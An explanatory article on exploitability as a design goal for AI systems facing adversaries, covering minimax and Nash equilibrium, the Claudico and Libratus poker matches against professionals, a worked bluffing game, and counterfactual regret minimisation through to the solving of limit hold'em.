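# Minimising exploitability as a design goal for AI systems that face adversaries

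## Zero-sum games, equilibrium and the definition of exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more the worst possible opponent can win against it, on average, than that opponent could win against perfect play. The measure belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, and researchers who write poker programs put it to practical use. It is also a candidate design goal for AI systems that people will try to beat. The reasoning is that a system with low exploitability will hold up even against an opponent who knows exactly how it works. The mathematics behind this reasoning is exact but narrow, and it depends on a few definitions.

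### Strategies and best responses

A *strategy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation a player can face. Researchers who train AI systems usually call this a policy. The rule can be random, in which case it includes the probability of each action. For example, one strategy for rock-paper-scissors is to throw rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Because strategies can be random and many games involve dealt cards or dice, game theorists judge a strategy by its average payoff over many plays. $u(x, y)$ denotes the average payoff of player 1 when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses strategy $y$.

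In a *two-player zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins the other loses, so player 2's payoff is $-u(x, y)$. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library of games for AI research, uses the term *general-sum* only for games with no constraint on the sum of the payoffs, so both players may gain or both may lose.

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given, fixed strategy of the others. It never needs to be random. A random strategy earns a weighted average of what its ingredients earn, and an average cannot exceed its largest item. To find the worst that can happen to a strategy in rock-paper-scissors, it is therefore enough to try it against three opponents: one who always throws rock, one who always throws paper and one who always throws scissors. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs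 to the row player are these:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

### The minimax theorem and the value of a game

Suppose one player has to announce a strategy before the other chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, announcing "rock" is hopeless. But Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out that the first mover is safe after announcing only a set of probabilities, with the dice still to roll. "A third each" leaves the second mover nothing to work with, since every reply then wins, loses and draws equally often. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. With the right random strategy, going first costs nothing:

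$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x, y)$$

On the left, player 1 commits to $x$ and player 2 then picks the reply that minimises player 1's payoff. On the right, player 2 commits first. The left side can never exceed the right, because the player who moves second can always ignore the other's choice. The *minimax theorem* is that the two sides are equal. They can differ if the players cannot randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the left side would then be −1 and the right side 1.

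The usual proof writes the first mover's problem as a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. Player 1 chooses probabilities to maximise a number $v$ that is at most the expected payoff against each single reply. Player 2's problem is the mirror image, and by a standard theorem on linear programs, the two problems have the same optimum.

In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ earns $p - s$ against constant rock, $s - r$ against constant paper and $r - p$ against constant scissors. These three numbers add to zero, so the smallest cannot be above zero, and it is zero only if all three are, which means $r = p = s = 1/3$.

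Both sides of the equation equal the *game value*, which is the average result player 1 can guarantee with best play. Player 2 can guarantee the negative of this value. The value is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, but it can differ from 0 in other games, since one seat at a poker table may be better than the other. When the players alternate seats, the values cancel, and Schmid (2021) concludes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a player who plays optimally from both seats cannot lose on average to anyone.

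A strategy that attains the left-hand side is a *maximin strategy*, meaning that its worst-case payoff is as high as possible. That guaranteed payoff is the player's *security level*. Both are defined for any finite game, with any number of players and any payoffs. Two-player zero-sum games are special because the security level equals the game value, which is also the most a player can get against an opponent who plays optimally.

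### Equilibrium, and why nobody has to guess which one

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The definition does not refer to worst cases. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) developed the theory for players who act independently and form no coalitions.

In two-player zero-sum games, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are maximin. Suppose $x$ and $y$ form an equilibrium. Player 2's strategy $y$ minimises player 1's payoff against $x$, so player 1 receives the worst-case payoff of $x$. A strategy with a better worst case would earn more than this against $y$, so player 1 would gain by switching, which an equilibrium rules out. So $x$ is maximin, and by the same reasoning so is $y$. Conversely, suppose both players use maximin strategies. Player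 1 gets at least the value $v$ and player 2 gets at least $-v$. Since the payoffs sum to zero, each gets exactly that. Neither can gain by switching, because the opponent's strategy still guarantees the opponent at least the same payoff.

It follows that equilibrium strategies are *interchangeable*, meaning that if $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria, then so are $(x, y')$ and $(x', y)$. A game may have infinitely many equilibria, but a player can compute any one of them privately and play its own strategy from that equilibrium without needing to know which one the opponent has chosen. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) relies on this property for its program, which plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

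Outside zero-sum games, combining strategies from different equilibria can fail to produce an equilibrium, even in very simple games. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. But if one person chooses A from the first equilibrium and the other chooses B from the second, both receive 0.

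In zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable between players, but the separate decisions within one player's equilibrium strategies are not. Schmid describes a program that, at each turn, runs an equilibrium-finding algorithm a little longer and then acts on the latest answer. Although every move comes from some equilibrium strategy, the program can be badly exploitable, because moves from different equilibria need not combine into an equilibrium strategy.

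### Exploitability and what it guarantees

With the game value in hand, the central definition takes one line. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give it for a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) \;=\; v - \min_y u(x, y)$$

A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the strategy's payoff against the opponent's best response. It is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the value, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is maximin, which in a zero-sum game means it is an equilibrium strategy.

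The guarantee comes from rearranging. Let $x$ have exploitability $e$. Whatever strategy $y$ the opponent uses, player 1 earns at least the minimum over all possible replies, and that minimum is $v - e$ by definition. So

$$u(x, y) \;\ge\; v - e \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The argument holds even against an opponent who knows player 1's full strategy, because the minimum already covers the best reply to it. Secrecy can only raise player 1's earnings above this minimum. Johanson and colleagues call a strategy *ε-safe* if nobody can exploit it for more than ε.

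Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This strategy breaks even against constant rock and wins an average of 0.25 per round against constant scissors. Against constant paper, it loses half the rounds, when it throws rock, and wins a quarter of them, when it throws scissors, for an average loss of 0.25 per round. The value of the game is 0, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. Always throwing rock has exploitability 1, the largest the game allows. The uniform strategy has exploitability 0, so it doesn't lose to any opponent on average, but it also wins nothing on average from a player who always throws rock.

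The guarantee holds only against opponents who follow the rules of the game as written. The opponent may know the player's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand, built at the University of Tokyo, that uses a very fast camera to win every round of rock-paper-scissors. The uniform strategy always loses to it, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that both players choose without seeing the other's hand. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so an unexploitable player can lose any particular round, or a long run of them.

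### NashConv, and a word with several meanings

Researchers often want to score a whole set of strategies, one per player, instead of a single strategy. Lanctot and colleagues define *NashConv* for this purpose: for each player, take what that player could gain by switching alone to a best response, and add up the gains. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the set of strategies, $\pi_{-i}$ for those of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff,

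$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) \;=\; \sum_i \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right].$$

In any game, the sum of the players' gains from switching to a best response is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, it also equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The current payoffs sum to zero, so adding the two gains leaves the best payoff anyone can get against $y$, which is $v$ plus the exploitability of $y$, and the best payoff anyone can get against $x$, which is $-v$ plus the exploitability of $x$. The terms $v$ and $-v$ cancel, leaving the sum of the two exploitabilities.

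The equality holds only for the total. If the rock-heavy player from the example faces an opponent who always throws paper, the rock-heavy player loses 0.25 per round and could win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 1.25. The paper player is already playing a best response and could gain nothing by switching. NashConv is therefore 1.25, which matches the sum of the exploitabilities, 0.25 for the rock-heavy strategy and 1 for constant paper. Yet the paper player has the more exploitable strategy, because a player's incentive to switch reflects the weaknesses of the opponent's strategy and is a poor measure of the weaknesses of the player's own.

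Outside two-player zero-sum games, even the total loses its connection to safety, because there is no single game value from which to measure a shortfall. A NashConv of zero means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't guarantee a player's payoff if the partner does something else. In the matching game, "both choose A" has a NashConv of zero, but a player committed to A gets 0 if the partner chooses B. Tossing a coin between A and B secures an average of one half, which is the security level.

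Published exploitability figures need some care because papers define the term differently. Lanctot and colleagues use "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players, as does Schmid. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), a paper on shrinking large games, also takes the average over two players. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses the undivided sum, and Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses*, treat "exploitability" and "NashConv" as synonyms for games with any number of players. The pair of strategies in the last example would score 0.625 under the averaged definition and 1.25 under the undivided one. Only the figure for a single strategy, measured from the game value, gives one player the guarantee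 derived above.

### What exploitability does not measure

A program can have a good record against a pool of opponents and still be highly exploitable. Its record depends on who is in the pool, and results can be circular, with one program beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. Johanson and colleagues ran a tournament in two-player Texas hold'em with seven poker programs. For each program they computed a counter-strategy tuned to that program alone, and then played every counter-strategy against every program. One of the seven, a failed experiment of theirs called A60, beat all six of the counter-strategies tuned to other programs, by an average of about 173 thousandths of a small bet per hand (the small bet is the fixed unit of the early betting rounds). Judged by those six matches alone, it would have seemed a strong program. But the counter-strategy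 tuned to A60 won 2,170 thousandths per hand from it, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

Two strategies can also have the same exploitability when one is much stronger than the other. Schmid compares a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both lose to their worst-case opponent, so they are equally exploitable. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to that opponent, but not how hard it is to find the play that beats it.

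In image recognition, "robustness" usually refers more narrowly to how well a classifier resists an attacker who alters the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to change the label. The robustness score is the share of photographs on which no alteration up to a set size succeeds. Like exploitability, it measures a worst case, but it covers only the changes the researcher chooses to allow, whereas exploitability covers everything the rules of a game permit. A classifier can therefore withstand every small change to the pixels and still fail when someone rotates the photograph. The score is also an accuracy, with no game value to compare it to.

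Decision theorists use "exploitable" in another sense. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applies the word to an agent that will accept a series of trades, called a *money pump*, that leads to a guaranteed loss. In the standard example, the agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three pennies less. The agent loses because its own preferences are circular. Its loss is certain, whereas an exploitable poker player's is an average, and whoever offers the trades needs no skill at any game. Neither kind of exploitability implies the other. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent with orderly preferences may throw rock every round, and an agent with circular preferences may play the uniform strategy.

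Bales examines an argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising the average of some numerical measure of value. The argument is that competent systems will avoid sure losses, and so will obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Bales objects that money-pump arguments exist for only three of the four axioms. Nobody has produced one for the fourth, continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of a bad outcome should not outweigh a definite benefit. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of disaster, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the agent pays a fixed price for an ever smaller benefit but never takes a sure loss.

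## The argument from poker and the premises it needs

Noam Brown built poker programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. In a 2023 podcast interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he explained that the goal had been low exploitability because humans are good at finding weaknesses. He said "people are going to try to adapt and try to exploit your system", so nobody should deploy a program on the assumption that its opponents will keep playing the same way. The poker team therefore looked for an equilibrium that the other players could not beat even if they knew the program's policy.

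An opponent who keeps probing a strategy may learn enough about it to play close to the best response. The argument concludes that a designer who expects this should judge each strategy by its exploitability, which in a two-player zero-sum game is zero for an equilibrium strategy. The designer also doesn't need to know who the opponents will be. Tuomas Sandholm, who supervised Brown's doctorate, says in the *Tuomas Sandholm* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the method uses only the rules of the game and the assumption of a rational opponent, with no records of how particular humans or programs have played.

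### Two matches against professionals

The main evidence comes from two matches that Sandholm organised at a casino in Pittsburgh. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, the dealer turns up to five shared cards face up, and there are four rounds of betting, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Both players started every hand with 20,000 chips. The *big blind*, a forced bet that serves as the unit of winnings, was 100 chips, and an *mBB* is a thousandth of a big blind. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every hand twice, with the human side and the program swapping cards.

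In the spring of 2015, four leading specialists played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won 732,713 chips, or about 92 mBB per hand. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's three creators, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. An earlier version of the program had won the 2014 computer poker competition, beating every other entrant by a significant margin. Ganzfried points out that most rival programs play a fixed approximation of equilibrium, while top professionals adapt and go after the smallest weakness they think they see.

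Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, thought that Claudico's biggest weakness was the way it rounded bets. The full game is far too large to solve, so the researchers had solved a simplified version with a limited choice of bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico picked one of the two nearest sizes at random, usually the closer one, and replied to that. If the opponent bet 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes were zero and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as no bet one time in six. Its count of the pot could then stay wrong for several rounds. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was following a strategy computed for about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, although it needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. Such mistakes were rare, but Ganzfried warns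 that they add up against people who know about them and try to provoke them.

In Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Jason Les, another of the professionals, described a second weakness. Claudico often *limped*, meaning it matched the big blind when it could have raised, and it did so with too many bad hands, which gave away that it was weak. Les was down 228,066 chips after a week but did better later, according to *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015).

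It is hard to say how much the professionals gained from any of this. Ganzfried, relying on the players' own analysis, thinks Claudico profited overall from the hands it limped. Its enormous bets, such as one of about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700, caused similar confusion. Polk and the programmers agreed that Claudico was bluffing with the wrong hands, and the programmers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Afterwards Dong Kim, another professional, told Ganzfried that those bets had been making money.

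Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that their new program, Libratus, won the second match, in January 2017. It beat four professionals by 147 mBB per hand over 120,000 hands (p = 0.0002) and finished ahead of each of them individually. Les and Kim played in both matches. The organisers deliberately made it easy for the humans to look for weaknesses. The players had 20 days, any software they liked and help from outsiders. Every evening they received records of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded. They also had special keys for betting unusual fractions of the pot, and they coordinated their use of different bet sizes to probe for weaknesses.

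Libratus countered this by ranking, each night, the opening-round bet sizes that the humans had used, giving priority to those that were common and far from any size it had already solved. It computed replies to about three of them and added the finished ones to its strategy by morning. "The weakness disappears the next day," the professional Jimmy Chou complained in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017). The program was repairing its own strategy, mostly without trying to profit from the humans' habits. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, contrasts this with the usual approach of modelling an opponent and attacking the opponent's mistakes, which tends to expose the attacker to a counter-attack. One version of the nightly repair, though, assumed that opponents would keep using the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm concede that this "can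 be viewed as more risky and even exploitative", so Libratus used the result only against opponents who did bet that size most of the time.

### What the matches cannot separate

Claudico and Libratus were both attempts to approximate an equilibrium, so Claudico's loss and Libratus's win are not a controlled comparison of an exploitable program with an unexploitable one. In an interview with TIME, which Fortune (2017) published, Sandholm said that each of Libratus's three parts had important advances over its predecessor. Libratus also used about 12 million core hours of computing, whereas Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, put the earlier program's total at over one million.

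Libratus was also stronger against an opponent that did not adapt. It beat Baby Tartanian8, the program that had won the 2016 computer competition, by 63 mBB per hand. So some of its improvement over Claudico would probably have shown up against humans who never looked for a weakness. It is also not known how exploitable Libratus was. Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability exactly only in scaled-down versions of poker, because the full game has about $10^{161}$ decision points.

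The nightly repairs are just as hard to assess. Spice and Allen report that after nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by 459,154 chips, or 93 mBB per hand. Its final lead was 1,766,250 chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, so it must have won about 185 mBB per hand over the rest of the match. The increase is what one would expect if the repairs were working, but it is only a little more than one standard error, given the luck implied by the match's own p-value, and the humans may have been getting tired. Neither match was a proper test, which would have the same professionals study two programs with equal records against a fixed set of opponents, one much more exploitable than the other.

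### A bluffing game with one bet

The causal claim is easier to check in a game small enough to solve by hand. Ganzfried describes one from Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen's book *The Mathematics of Poker*. In its simplest version, the pot is 1 and the only possible bet is 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a sure winner or nothing, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet or *check*, which means showing the cards without a bet. If the bettor bets, the caller can either fold and give up the pot or put in 1 as well and see the cards.

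With the winner, betting is never worse than checking, so the bettor always bets. What remains is how often to bluff. Let $b$ be the probability of betting with an empty hand and $c$ the probability that the caller calls. A winning hand earns 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls, for an average of $1 + c$. A bluff earns 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, for an average of $1 - 2c$. The bettor's average payoff per hand is therefore

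$$u(b, c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,(1 - 2c).$$

| | Caller never calls | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never bluff** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Bluff with half the empty hands** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Always bluff** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At $b = 1/2$ the terms in $c$ cancel, and the bettor earns 0.75 whatever the caller does. One bet in three is then a bluff. The caller risks 1 to win 2, so calling breaks even exactly when one bet in three is a bluff, and knowing the bettor's probabilities is no help. In the same way, a caller who calls half the time holds the bettor to 0.75 whatever the bettor does. The value of the game is 0.75. (The two players' payoffs add up to the pot of 1. Crediting each player with half the pot in advance would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's decisions.)

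A bettor who never bluffs earns 0.5 once the caller learns to fold every time, and one who always bluffs earns the same once the caller learns to call every time. Both strategies have exploitability 0.25. In general, a bettor who bluffs with a fraction $b$ of the empty hands has exploitability $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|b - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, so a small error in the bluffing rate can reduce earnings only slightly. Bluffing with 40% of the empty hands, for example, gives up at most 0.05 per hand.

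Balanced play can look reckless. If the bettor can bet any amount up to $n$, then in equilibrium the bettor bets all of it, bluffing with a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the empty hands, and the caller calls with probability $1/(n+1)$. With $n = 9$, the bettor bluffs with 90% of the empty hands and earns 0.95 per hand. Ganzfried points out that, by the same logic, a player would bet a million to win a pot of 1. Claudico's huge bets were therefore not mistakes in themselves, though its choice of hands for them may have been.

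### The five premises

The bluffing game satisfies all five conditions the argument needs. A designer applying the argument elsewhere has to show that they hold there too, and the same game illustrates what goes wrong without each one.

- Opponents adapt. Against a caller who folds every time and never changes, always bluffing earns 1 and balanced play earns 0.75.
- The contest has two players and is zero-sum. With a second caller at the table, the two callers could cooperate against the bettor, or one caller's mistakes could benefit the other. Brown and Sandholm give the absence of such effects as an advantage of two-player poker.
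- The designer can lower exploitability and check that it is low. Here one line of algebra does both. In no-limit hold'em, no computer can go through the whole game even once.
- The price in lost winnings is acceptable. Balanced play gives up 0.25 per hand against the caller who always folds, and someone has to decide whether the protection is worth that much.
- The game that the designer modelled is the game that people play. Suppose the bettor hesitates before every bluff and the caller notices. The caller now folds to every real bet and calls every bluff, and the balanced strategy earns only 0.25, half of what a bettor who never bluffs would get.

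The last problem is practical. A program can end up playing a slightly different game from the one on the table. The organisers of the Libratus match let the humans draw conclusions from the program's thinking time, so Brown and Sandholm had to make sure this time did not depend on its cards. Claudico also played a slightly different game when it miscounted pots.

The five premises support different parts of the argument. The guarantee doesn't depend on opponents adapting, since balanced bluffing earns 0.75 whether or not the caller learns. Adaptation matters because it makes the guarantee worth what the designer gives up for it. If no opponent ever adapted, a designer would do better to find out how the opponents play and compute the best response.

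### Do opponents adapt?

The poker professionals studied the programs they played. Those who faced Claudico in 2015 had been able to watch its predecessor beforehand, and those who faced Libratus in 2017 shared notes every day. As the 2017 match went on, they began to bet more aggressively early in each hand. Carnegie Mellon University says this was to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. But few people who play against a computer program will work as hard as these players, whom the organisers had chosen for their skill and paid to try. In 2017 the players spent hours a day on analysis, and $120,000 of the $200,000 prize depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

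Many opponents hardly adapt. A lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's 2015 poker course compares the game to jiu-jitsu, where almost any move works against a beginner and far fewer work against someone experienced. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that even in rock-paper-scissors, people who have just won are slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw. An opponent who knows this can gain an edge that choosing throws uniformly at random would not give.

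When Brown and Sandholm removed low-probability actions from the last two betting rounds of Libratus's precomputed strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from a loss of 8 mBB per hand to a win of 18, although the margins of error overlap. They consider this kind of trimming useful against programs that don't adjust, but it also makes play more predictable and so more exploitable, and they left it out of the last two rounds against the humans. Trimming doesn't always increase exploitability. Ganzfried cites a program for *limit* hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, that became less exploitable after some trimming.

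How quickly opponents adapt matters as much as whether they do. If a caller starts by folding every time, always bluffing earns 1 per hand until the caller catches on and 0.5 per hand afterwards, while balanced play earns 0.75 throughout. Always bluffing therefore earns more over the whole match if the caller needs more than half of the hands to catch on. The bettor does better still by noticing the change and returning to balanced play. Professionals play roughly this way. Some teachers quoted by Scientific American recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and exploiting opponents only after watching them for a while. The former professional Igor Kurganov adds that players make fewer such adjustments against people who seem as good as they are. Sandholm said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group had methods for exploiting weak players but did not use them in the Libratus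 match, because the professionals had so few weaknesses and were experts at counter-exploitation.

So the premise is false of many individual opponents, but the argument doesn't need it to be true of all of them. One person can find a weakness and tell everyone else, as the professionals did each evening. This matters more for software than for a human player, because every copy of a program has the same weakness and a fix may take time. Opponents can also learn in advance by studying recorded games. The premise is most plausible when a fixed system plays many times for high stakes against people who can compare notes. It is weakest for short, casual encounters, where hardly anyone has the time or motive to learn how the system plays. A designer who doesn't know which situation to expect has some reason to prepare for repeated, high-stakes play, and the strength of that reason depends on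 how much harm a successful exploit would do.

### Early claims of transfer beyond poker

The researchers meant the argument to apply beyond card games. After the 2015 match, Crowe quoted Sandholm as saying that beating humans was "just a milestone along the way" to AI that helps people negotiate or make decisions without all the facts. In 2017 Sandholm wrote that the algorithms behind Libratus had "potential applicability" to fields including negotiation, cybersecurity, military applications, business strategy, political campaigns and medical treatment planning. Frank Pfenning, then head of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, imagined a smartphone that would negotiate the best price on a new car.

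The algorithms are not specific to poker, but the guarantee depends on the premises, and several of these examples fit them poorly. Haggling over a car, for example, is zero-sum only if the sale is certain to go ahead. If the sale can fall through, the buyer and the seller can both lose.

Military planning is the area with the most public information, and nearly all of it concerns funding. Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, to build game-theoretic software for defence. Quartz, citing WIRED, reports that it had a two-year, $10 million contract with the US Army. According to the contract database HigherGov, the Air Force Research Laboratory followed in December 2020 with a contract worth up to about $2.7 million. According to the project summary, most military settings are imperfect-information games, but planners do not treat them as such. Carnegie Mellon University has said that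 the company "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence, which implies that somebody is using them. The same description lists "opponent exploitation" next to game theory, so the products evidently do more than minimise exploitability.

Rowe and Skalnes (2019), in *Project Report*, give a more detailed assessment from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their grant was originally for a study of whether Libratus could be applied to military strategy, though that work ended up in an appendix to a report on a different subject. They were enthusiastic about the idea, and argued that Libratus's methods could solve a naval game they had sketched, in which ships move between points on a map, scan for the enemy, lay mines and set out decoys. But they concluded that the methods work only where the actions, goals and setting are clearly defined, and that the answer is only as good as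 the wargame. For example, the program would not account for retaliation unless the rules included it. It might also find a winning trick that makes no sense at sea, such as laying a ring of mines around its own ship and sailing in circles.

In a more recent call for proposals, listed by G2Xchange, the US military asks for software that can compute approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. It describes current planning as slow, dependent on human labour and able to explore only a tiny fraction of possible courses of action, so the earlier contracts had evidently not met the need. None of these sources reports a measured result, such as whether plans made with the software beat plans made without it, although a military user might well keep such a result secret.

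## Computing a hard-to-exploit strategy and measuring what remains

The argument from poker relies on designers being able to lower a strategy's exploitability and then measure how much remains. For two-player zero-sum games up to a certain size, researchers can do both exactly. In larger games they can still build very strong programs, but exploitability is harder to measure. Finding an opponent that beats a program proves that the program is exploitable by at least the margin of its loss, but failing to find one proves very little.

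### Minimising regret one decision at a time

The standard way to compute an equilibrium strategy for poker is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR trains a program through *self-play*, in which it plays against copies of itself. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. If both players keep their average regret low over many rounds of self-play, their average strategies come close to an equilibrium.

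Tracking the regret for every complete strategy is infeasible even in small games. Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game that researchers use for tests, has only 288 decision points but over $10^{86}$ non-random strategies (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). CFR instead keeps separate regret totals at each decision point, which covers all the situations that the player cannot tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that keeping these local regrets low also keeps the regret for the whole game low.

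In each training round, the program does the following at every decision point:

1. It works out what each action would earn, given both players' current strategies. It weights each possible situation by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play would lead there. It leaves out the probability of its own earlier choices, because otherwise it would never reconsider a line of play it had abandoned. This is the "counterfactual" part.
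2. It subtracts what its current mix of actions earns from what each single action would earn. The difference is that action's regret for the round, and the program adds it to a running total.
3. It sets the next round's probabilities in proportion to the running totals, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it gives every action the same probability.

The third step is called *regret matching*. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trace it to a 2000 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

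The bluffing game with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the bettor currently bluffs with 20% of empty hands, and the caller's running totals are 0.3 for calling and 0.1 for folding, so the caller calls 75% of the time. When the caller faces a bet, the bettor's winning hand has weight 0.5 and the bluff has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Calling loses 1 to the winning hand and gains 2 from the bluff, for a weighted value of −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Folding is worth 0, so the caller's current mix is worth 0.75 × (−0.3) = −0.225.

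| Caller facing a bet | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Running total before the round | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Probability this round | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Value this round | −0.300 | 0 |
| Regret this round | −0.075 | 0.225 |
| Running total after the round | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Probability next round | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The caller now calls less often, which makes sense against someone who seldom bluffs. But in the same round the bettor was facing a caller who called 75% of the time, so the bettor has learned to bluff even less. Once the caller calls only 41% of the time, bluffing becomes profitable again and the bettor starts to bluff more. The two can keep circling the equilibrium for a long time. Their average strategies do settle, so the program's final strategy is the average over all the rounds. Playing the average has the same effect as picking one training round at random before each hand and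 using that round's strategy until the hand ends.

The proof that the average works is short. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' strategies in round $t$, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their averages, and $\bar{u}$ player 1's average payoff over all the rounds. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $e$. For player 1, this means that no single strategy would have earned more than $\bar{u} + e$ on average against $y_1, y_2, \dots$, which is the same as playing against $\bar{y}$. For player 2, it means that no single strategy would have held player 1 below $\bar{u} - e$. So

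$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + e, \qquad \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \ge \bar{u} - e,$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \;\le\; 2e.$$

The left side is the NashConv of the pair $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities. Neither player can gain more than $2e$ by switching strategies, so the averages form a *$2e$-equilibrium*, and neither strategy has exploitability above $2e$.

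With regret matching, average regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. In the worst case, making a strategy ten times more accurate therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. Actual runs usually need far fewer rounds.

### Limit hold'em, solved and checked

In 2015, a group at the University of Alberta solved two-player *limit* hold'em, in which all bet sizes are fixed, with a program called Cepheus. The game has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging those that are equivalent by symmetry. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative running totals to zero after every round, so an action that starts to look good is played again at once. The totals and the strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, but the group compressed them to 11. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days.

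To find out how good the result was, the group computed the best response to it exactly. The computation holds the program's strategy fixed and works backwards from the ends of the hand. At each of the opponent's decision points, it weights every hand the program might hold by the probability that the program would have played this way with it, finds the average result of each action, and keeps the best action. In the caller's sum above, for example, calling is worth −0.3 against a bettor who bluffs with 20% of the empty hands, and folding is worth 0, so the best response is to fold. This method doesn't require knowing the value of the game, because that value cancels when one averages over both seats. But the computation has to cover the entire game, which experts long thought infeasible for limit hold'em, until researchers found shortcuts based on the game's structure.

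The best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 mBB per hand. Bowling and colleagues had set 1 mBB as the threshold for calling the game "essentially" solved. They justify it by imagining an opponent who always makes the best reply and plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so after that many hands, a strategy that loses an average of 1 mBB per hand would still be ahead by luck about one time in twenty.

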